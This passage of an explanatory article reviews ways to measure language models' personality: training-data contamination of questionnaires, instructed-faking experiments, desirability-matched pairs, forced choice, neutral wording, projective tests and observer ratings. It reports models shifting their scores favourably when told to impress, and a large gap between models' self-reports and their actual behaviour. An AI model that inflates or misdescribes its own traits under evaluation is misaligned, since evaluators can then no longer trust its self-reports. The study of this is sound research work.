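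These numbers are invented, but models seem to differ little on personality questionnaires. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores. Models' familiarity with the questions also appears to vary a great deal, at least for the BFI-44. The result for the Cognitive Reflection Test therefore offers little reassurance about rankings of models, though it does show that researchers need to measure the effect of familiarity rather than assume that it ruins a test.

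Someone who has filled in the same questionnaire five times has usually seen only the items, while a model may also have learned from the scoring key, the manual and hundreds of papers about the results. Researchers can ask people whether they have taken a test before and exclude those who have. This works less well for models, because their answers to that question are unreliable and every capable chatbot may have encountered the Big Five.

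### How a new test becomes familiar

Researchers can write new questionnaires, but a questionnaire is new to a model only until its items enter the model's training data. This can happen through publication. Other researchers need the items and the scoring key to check a study, so authors put them in an appendix or a public code repository. Developers' web crawlers can then collect them, along with later papers that quote the items and explain what they measure. Malberg and colleagues published their 30,000 test cases with a request not to train models on them, but a developer could still collect the file by accident.

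Giving the test to a model can also expose the test to the model's developer. Speed typed the MMPI-2, a questionnaire that its publisher keeps off the open web, into OpenAI's consumer chat service. The service's terms at the time generally allowed the company to train on conversations unless users opted out. This was common practice. In 2024, Simone Balloccu and colleagues examined 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models in this way within a year. The estimate counts samples the company could have used, whether or not it did.

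Keeping the items secret and running the test only on the researchers' own computers would avoid both routes. But the researchers could then test only models with downloadable weights, and readers would have to trust a questionnaire they couldn't see.

A published test also loses its novelty at different times for different models. A model whose training data ends before publication can't have learned the test from the paper, while its successor may have learned the items, the scoring key and the first model's results. If the two models' scores differ, the cause could be a change in character or the successor's knowledge of the test. Researchers can't retest the older model under new conditions once its developer has withdrawn it.

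## Test designs that measure or reduce the distortion

Three problems can distort a model's questionnaire score. Some answers sound better than others, the items are recognizable as part of a test, and the model may remember the questionnaire and its scoring key. Most designs address only one of these. For example, pairing equally attractive statements doesn't prevent the model from remembering the questionnaire, and a newly written questionnaire can still have an obvious best answer to every item.

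### Measuring how far a model can move its scores

Okada and colleagues adapted the instructed-faking experiment for language models in February 2026. They tested nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 personas with known Big Five traits. Each persona description had one sentence per trait, with adjectives that they strengthened or softened with modifiers such as "extremely" and "a bit" to match a target score. They drew the target scores at random but kept the correlations between traits that earlier research had found in people.

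Each model answered the questionnaire twice as each persona, once with instructions to be as honest as possible and once with instructions to present itself "in the best possible light". The items were in the same order both times. For each model and trait, the researchers calculated *d*z, the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a more favourable score. A large *d*z shows that nearly all the personas' scores moved in the same direction, though the changes may have been small.

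When the models rated 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale, all 45 shifts (five traits in each of nine models) were favourable and statistically significant. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable in size to human faking, although many human studies do not use *d*z.

The experiment measures how models answer when a prompt tells them to impress, so it partly tests how well they follow instructions. GPT-4's scores shifted with batch size without such a prompt. A model could have a large *d*z and no spontaneous shift, or the reverse.

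The honest answers are also an imperfect baseline. Both prompts first told the model that it would complete a personality questionnaire, and a similar label alone made GPT-4's single-item answers more favourable. The honest scores may therefore already include a desirability shift. If so, *d*z measures only the additional shift caused by the instruction to impress.

### Pairs of equally desirable statements

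Suppose a questionnaire contains "I finish what I start", which counts towards conscientiousness, and "I enjoy meeting new people", which counts towards extraversion. Judges rate both statements 8 out of 9 for desirability. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent who wants to impress can give both the highest rating. In a design that asks which statement is the better description, the respondent has to pick one. Picking the first raises the conscientiousness score at the expense of the extraversion score, and neither choice makes a better impression.

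Okada and colleagues arranged their 60 statements into 30 pairs matched for desirability. They used an optimisation program to find the closest matches while including each trait in 12 pairs and each combination of two traits in three. On the nine-point desirability scale, the gap within a pair averaged 0.03 points and was never more than 0.18. For example, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07. Undesirable statements were also paired, such as "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties", which both scored 1.03. The models answered on a seven-point scale, from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

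Scoring answers like these takes more than simple addition, which produces what psychologists call ipsative scores. These compare a respondent's traits with each other, but don't show whether one respondent has more of a trait than another. Suppose a scorer gives the right-hand trait as many points as the answer (1 to 7) and the left-hand trait 8 minus the answer, so that the two scores always add up to 8. Someone who is very diligent and very sociable will answer 4, "about the same", and so will someone who is neither. Both get 4 points for each trait.

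A statistical model can partly solve this problem by estimating trait levels from all the choices together. Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian item response model, which assigns each statement a value

*u* = *a* × *θ*,

where *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For a reversed item, *a* is negative. The answer depends on the difference between the two statements,

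*η* = (*u*right − *u*left)/√2,

and the probability of an answer of *k* or higher is 1/(1 + e^(*κ* − *η*)), where *κ* is a threshold that the researchers estimated for each pair and answer.

In the invented pair, suppose *a* is 1.5 for "I finish what I start" and 0.5 for "I enjoy meeting new people". A respondent one unit above average on both traits will lean towards the first statement, and one who is one unit below average on both will lean towards the second. Simple point scoring would make these two people seem to have opposite profiles. Fitting the statistical model to their answers on many pairs can show that they differ in their level on both traits.

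With the paired format, only four of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The other 41 were not necessarily zero, because with 50 personas a *d*z below about 0.28 does not reach the usual 5% threshold. The paired format generally reduced the shift most for the models that had shifted most on the rating scale, but some models still shifted noticeably.

### Checking the scores against known personas

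A questionnaire can resist faking and still produce useless scores. For example, if a model picks answers at random, an instruction to impress will not change its average score. Researchers can check for this by using personas with known traits. Okada and colleagues correlated the personas' target scores with the scores estimated from their honest answers. They considered a correlation of at least 0.70 strong and one between 0.50 and 0.70 acceptable.

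Ratings often recovered the personas better than pairs did, but most results for pairs were still at least 0.50. Pairs may have done worse partly because 60 statements produced 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The researchers recommend comparing the two formats with equal numbers of answers.

A correlation also doesn't detect an error that is the same for every persona. If all 50 honest extraversion scores were half a point too high, the correlation would not change. And the personas were described in adjectives close in meaning to the questionnaire's statements, so a model could do well by matching words. This design is a good test of whether a format preserves information from the prompt, but it can't show whether a model describes itself accurately.

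### What matched pairs cannot measure

Matching the statements in each pair by desirability creates a limitation. A statement that describes the favourable end of a trait usually sounds good, so its match will usually describe the favourable end of another trait. In every pair in the published inventory, both statements point towards the favourable ends of their traits or both point away from them.

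Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to mix normal and reversed items, which usually helps separate a respondent's overall level from the pattern of their traits. But all 12 mixed pairs include a neuroticism statement, and low neuroticism is the favourable end. For instance, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" are scored in opposite directions, but both describe an admirable person.

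Suppose a respondent's standing on all five traits improves by the same amount. If a pair contains two attractive statements, both now describe the respondent better, so the choice between them changes only if one reflects its trait more strongly than the other. Most of the improvement will therefore be missing from the scores. This is useful if the improvement is fake, but most of a real improvement would be missing too.

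Matched pairs can show whether a model is more conscientious than sociable, but they reveal much less about whether it is as considerate, calm and diligent overall as it appears on a rating scale. This limitation matters because models' favourable scores may reflect the character that developers trained them to have.

The persona check would not reveal this weakness. The personas were generated using human correlations, in which people with one favourable trait tend to have others. Given those correlations, a test that perfectly measured only how each trait compares with the persona's own average favourability would still correlate at about 0.74 with the target scores. This would count as strong recovery, even though the test contained no information about overall favourability.

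The matching also depends on who judges desirability. The ratings describe how desirable each statement would be in an adult person. Making friends easily and doing chores promptly may be equally desirable in a person, but a model presenting itself as a good assistant could reasonably favor doing chores promptly. An employer hiring a salesperson might favor making friends easily. Okada and colleagues recommend collecting new desirability ratings for other cultures and settings, and it would make sense to collect them for assistants too.

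Nobody appears to have repeated the batch-size experiment with matched pairs. Researchers could present one pair or 20 pairs per prompt, without telling the model to make a good impression, and see whether the scores still shift. This would test whether matched pairs reduce the distortion that Salecha and colleagues found.

### Looser matching and simpler scoring

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, used an earlier and less strict version of forced choice. They divided the 120 items of an IPIP questionnaire into groups of three and asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rank the items in each group by how well they described the model. The items in a group could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale. Relative to the length of the scale, this limit is about ten times the largest gap in Okada and colleagues'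 pairs, so one item in a group often sounds better than another.

A normal item scored 1 point if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, with the signs flipped for reversed items. The scores in a group of three normal items therefore always add up to zero. Extraversion was much lower on this test than on ratings, and Li and colleagues interpret the lower scores as closer to the models' real characteristics. But a model can get a low extraversion score just because it ranks the conscientiousness and agreeableness items higher. Without a statistical model like the one for the pairs, the scores don't show how extraverted the language model is.

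Li and colleagues also report that forced choice was more consistent, with an index between 0.78 and 0.93, compared with 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings. However, the two indices measure different things. For forced choice, the index is the share of presentations in which a model ranked two items in their more common order, when the researchers showed each group in all six possible orders. Random rankings would score about 0.66. For ratings, it is

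1 − |average of normal items − average of reversed items after reversal|/7,

which would be close to 1 for a model that chose numbers at random, because both averages would be near 4. The figures therefore don't establish that forced choice is more reliable.

The low rating index for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33, shows a serious problem. It corresponds to an average difference of 4.7 points, out of a possible 6, between normal and reversed items. Forced choice prevents one common cause of such differences, since a model can't agree with every item in a group. But the model may still prefer whichever item comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies with conflicting findings on how forced choice affects models. In one of them, models' survey answers became close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Testers therefore need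 to vary the order, as both forced-choice studies did.

The experiment did not include an instruction to make a good impression, so it can't show whether loose matching reduces faking.

### Rewriting items so that neither answer sounds better

Another approach, evaluative neutralisation, keeps the rating scale but rewords the items so that respondents can't easily tell whether a high or low rating would look better. For example, "I am disorganised" might become "I decide what to do next as I go along", which respondents can agree with without admitting a fault or disagree with without boasting.

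Neutral items are easier to score than matched pairs because each answer concerns one trait and an ordinary scoring key is enough. But existing questionnaires contain few of them. Only four of the 60 statements that Okada and colleagues used had desirability ratings between 4 and 6, and all four measured extraversion or openness. Researchers who want neutral items for the other three traits usually have to write them.

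Psychologists have developed less evaluative personality questionnaires for people. *A less evaluative measure of Big Five personality* (Wood, Anglim and Horwood, 2022) examined how the items of such a questionnaire group together and how well its scores predict other measures. *Less Evaluative Measures of Personality in Job Applicant Contexts* (Wood, Anglim and Horwood, 2023) studied less evaluative items in a job-applicant setting. *The NB5I* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2023) compared a neutralised 120-item inventory with an IPIP questionnaire.

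Rewording items to sound neutral can also remove part of the trait they are meant to measure. Agreeableness, for example, includes treating people well, which is hard to describe without making it sound good. A neutral item about giving way in arguments may measure something narrower. Researchers therefore have to check that scores from the reworded items still predict what the original scores did.

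No published study appears to have given a neutralised Big Five inventory to language models under both honest and best-impression instructions. Song and colleagues came closest, but they rewrote items to make traits harder to recognise and did not measure how desirable the new items sounded. Making an item neutral can conflict with disguising its trait. For example, "I decide what to do next as I go along" is fairly neutral, but a model could easily recognise it as a conscientiousness item.

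### Disguising what the test measures

Projective tests hide their purpose more thoroughly. *GenPT*, published in June 2026, uses new pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences because models had shown signs of knowing the classic versions. In each session, a model playing a persona told stories about eight pictures, described ten inkblots and completed 20 sentences. A second model scored the responses using rules adapted from clinical practice, then converted the scores into Big Five levels or a risk level for depression or suicide.

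The researchers compared this method with standard questionnaires under three prompts. A neutral prompt gave no setting, one described a job interview and told the model to show its best self, and one described a confidential counselling room and asked for honest answers. They measured agreement with the neutral prompt using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also calculated the share of changed results that moved in the more common direction. A share of 50% means that equal numbers moved up and down.

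Qwen3-8B, one of three scoring models, scored the projective results below. Each cell gives the result for the job interview, then for counselling.

| What the test measured | Method | Agreement with neutral prompt | Changes in the more common direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | Questionnaire | 0.84, 0.85 | 60%, 61% |
| Big Five | Projective | 0.63, 0.58 | 52%, 50% |
| Depression | Questionnaire | 0.77, 0.76 | 52%, 51% |
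| Depression | Projective | −0.17, −0.08 | 55%, 50% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Questionnaire | 0.67, 0.79 | 71%, 88% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Projective | −0.11, 0.05 | 56%, 60% |

On the questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, most of the changed answers indicated fewer such thoughts. The projective results did not shift strongly in either direction. *GenPT* presents this as resistance to social desirability, but it is not good evidence of that. The projective measures of depression and suicide risk agreed with their own neutral results no better than chance, and random results would also show about as many increases as decreases.

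Results from the other scoring models make the findings even harder to interpret. With Intern-S1-mini as the scorer, 82% of the changes in depression risk under the job-interview prompt went in the healthier direction, compared with 52% for the questionnaire. Each percentage is based on at most 15 personas.

It is also unclear whether the questionnaire results show an attempt to look healthy. The counselling prompt, which asked for honesty, shifted answers furthest towards fewer suicidal thoughts, although the researchers expected it to encourage people to disclose distress. A model might instead have inferred that a person in counselling was receiving help.

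For personas with known traits, the questionnaire identified the correct Big Five level 37% of the time, compared with 24–33% for the projective method. For depression risk, the projective method was right for three to six of the 15 personas and the questionnaire for two. Random guessing among the four risk levels would be right for about four, so neither method clearly worked.

The scoring model can add its own error. In a further test, the researchers placed a supportive counselling conversation before the assessment, which should have lowered the persona's depression. When three models scored the same responses, the average result changed by 0.80 of a risk level with Qwen3-8B, by 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini and not at all with Phi-4-mini. A tester who replaces rating scales with stories therefore has to validate the scoring model as well as the test.

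### Asking about someone else

Survey researchers sometimes ask what other people would say about a sensitive question, because respondents then have less reason to protect their own image. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried this with three models that simulated voters. Each model answered ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, as 5,441 imaginary respondents. The original question might ask whether government should spend more on health insurance, and the new version asked how "this respondent" would assess it. They also made the wording of some questions more neutral.

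This study has a better benchmark for accuracy than most because real people had answered the same questions. The researchers calculated a desirability gap, which has a maximum of 1 and is positive when a model's answers lean further towards the socially approved option than people's do. With the original wording, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

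The full rewording reduced the average absolute gap by 0.065 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1 mini, but increased it by 0.043 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only the Llama 3.1 8B result was reliable enough across questions to suggest that it would apply to new ones. Changing only the grammatical person reduced the gap reliably for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, so third-person wording is the most promising part of the method.

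Chapala and colleagues also tried a preamble that asked for sincere answers and promised that nobody would judge them. For GPT-4.1 mini, the preamble increased the average size of the gap by 0.065, about a third of its original value. Asking for honesty is evidently not a reliable way to get an undistorted baseline, at least from that model.

The gap may partly reflect political views. On every question with a socially approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a model with left-leaning views would have a positive gap even if social approval didn't affect its answers. The result also concerns models that imitate voters. Asking "What would this respondent say?" makes that task clearer, but a model describing itself has no separate respondent to describe. Researchers would have to test whether asking "How would this assistant behave?" has a similar effect.

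### Writing questions that models have not seen

Writing new items is the most direct way to guard against answers drawn from memory. Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026. For 240 of the items, the model rated a statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible replies.

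Contreras also tried to make the wording less judgemental. Almost every model would disagree with a statement that it refuses requests "unnecessarily", so he used phrases such as declining "requests that others might consider acceptable". He avoided words like "always" and "enjoy", and reversed about half the rating items.

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. The answers formed five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each group, and the groups were almost the same in two separate halves of the data. Yet the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their replies.

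Noise in the ratings does not explain the whole gap. Contreras estimated that ratings this noisy would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Measures that don't depend on raters gave a similar result. For example, models that described themselves as more verbose did not reliably write more words (*r* = 0.12).

Memory of a published scoring key can't easily explain these results, because the questionnaire was new. But it was still easy to tell what the items measured, and the largest group, responsiveness, combined many qualities of a good assistant, so models could choose favourable answers without having seen the test.

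The models' rankings on rating items were unrelated to their rankings on situation items about the same habits (average correlation −0.07), so at least one of the two formats must measure those habits poorly. Contreras has since released the questionnaire and its scoring code, so later models may learn both in training.

A tester can also have observers judge what a model does instead of asking the model to describe itself. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, used other AI agents as observers and found that the observers' ratings matched human judgements better than the model's own answers did. Averaging ratings from more observers improved the results, up to about five to seven observers.

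AI observers may share the biases of the models they judge. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well. Adding more AI judges would not fix this if they all made the same error, so people need to provide some of the ratings.

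### Comparing the designs

The table includes designs that only measure a distortion, because they are often needed to check whether another design has reduced it.

| Design | What it removes or measures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and best-impression instructions | Measures how far a model moves its scores on request | Any shift already present in the honest answers |
| Personas with known traits | Shows whether a format preserves the traits in the prompt | Whether the model describes itself accurately |
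| Closely matched pairs with a statistical model | Most instructed faking, and agreement with everything | Overall favourability, recognition of the test, memory |
| Loosely matched groups with simple points | Agreement with everything | Differences in desirability, scores that are hard to compare, recognition, memory |
| Neutral wording | Part of the reason to prefer one answer | Recognition and memory; its effect on models' faking is untested |
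| New projective tests | Memory of published pictures, and most clues in the wording | Unstable results and errors by the scoring model |
| Third-person questions | Some of the lean towards approved answers in simulated surveys | Recognition and memory; its effect on self-description is untested |
| New items about chatbot behaviour | Memory of published items and keys, until the items enter training data | Obvious traits, favourable answers, a gap between self-report and behaviour |
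| Ratings by observers | The model's own description of itself | Biases that AI observers share, and behaviour that the sample doesn't include |
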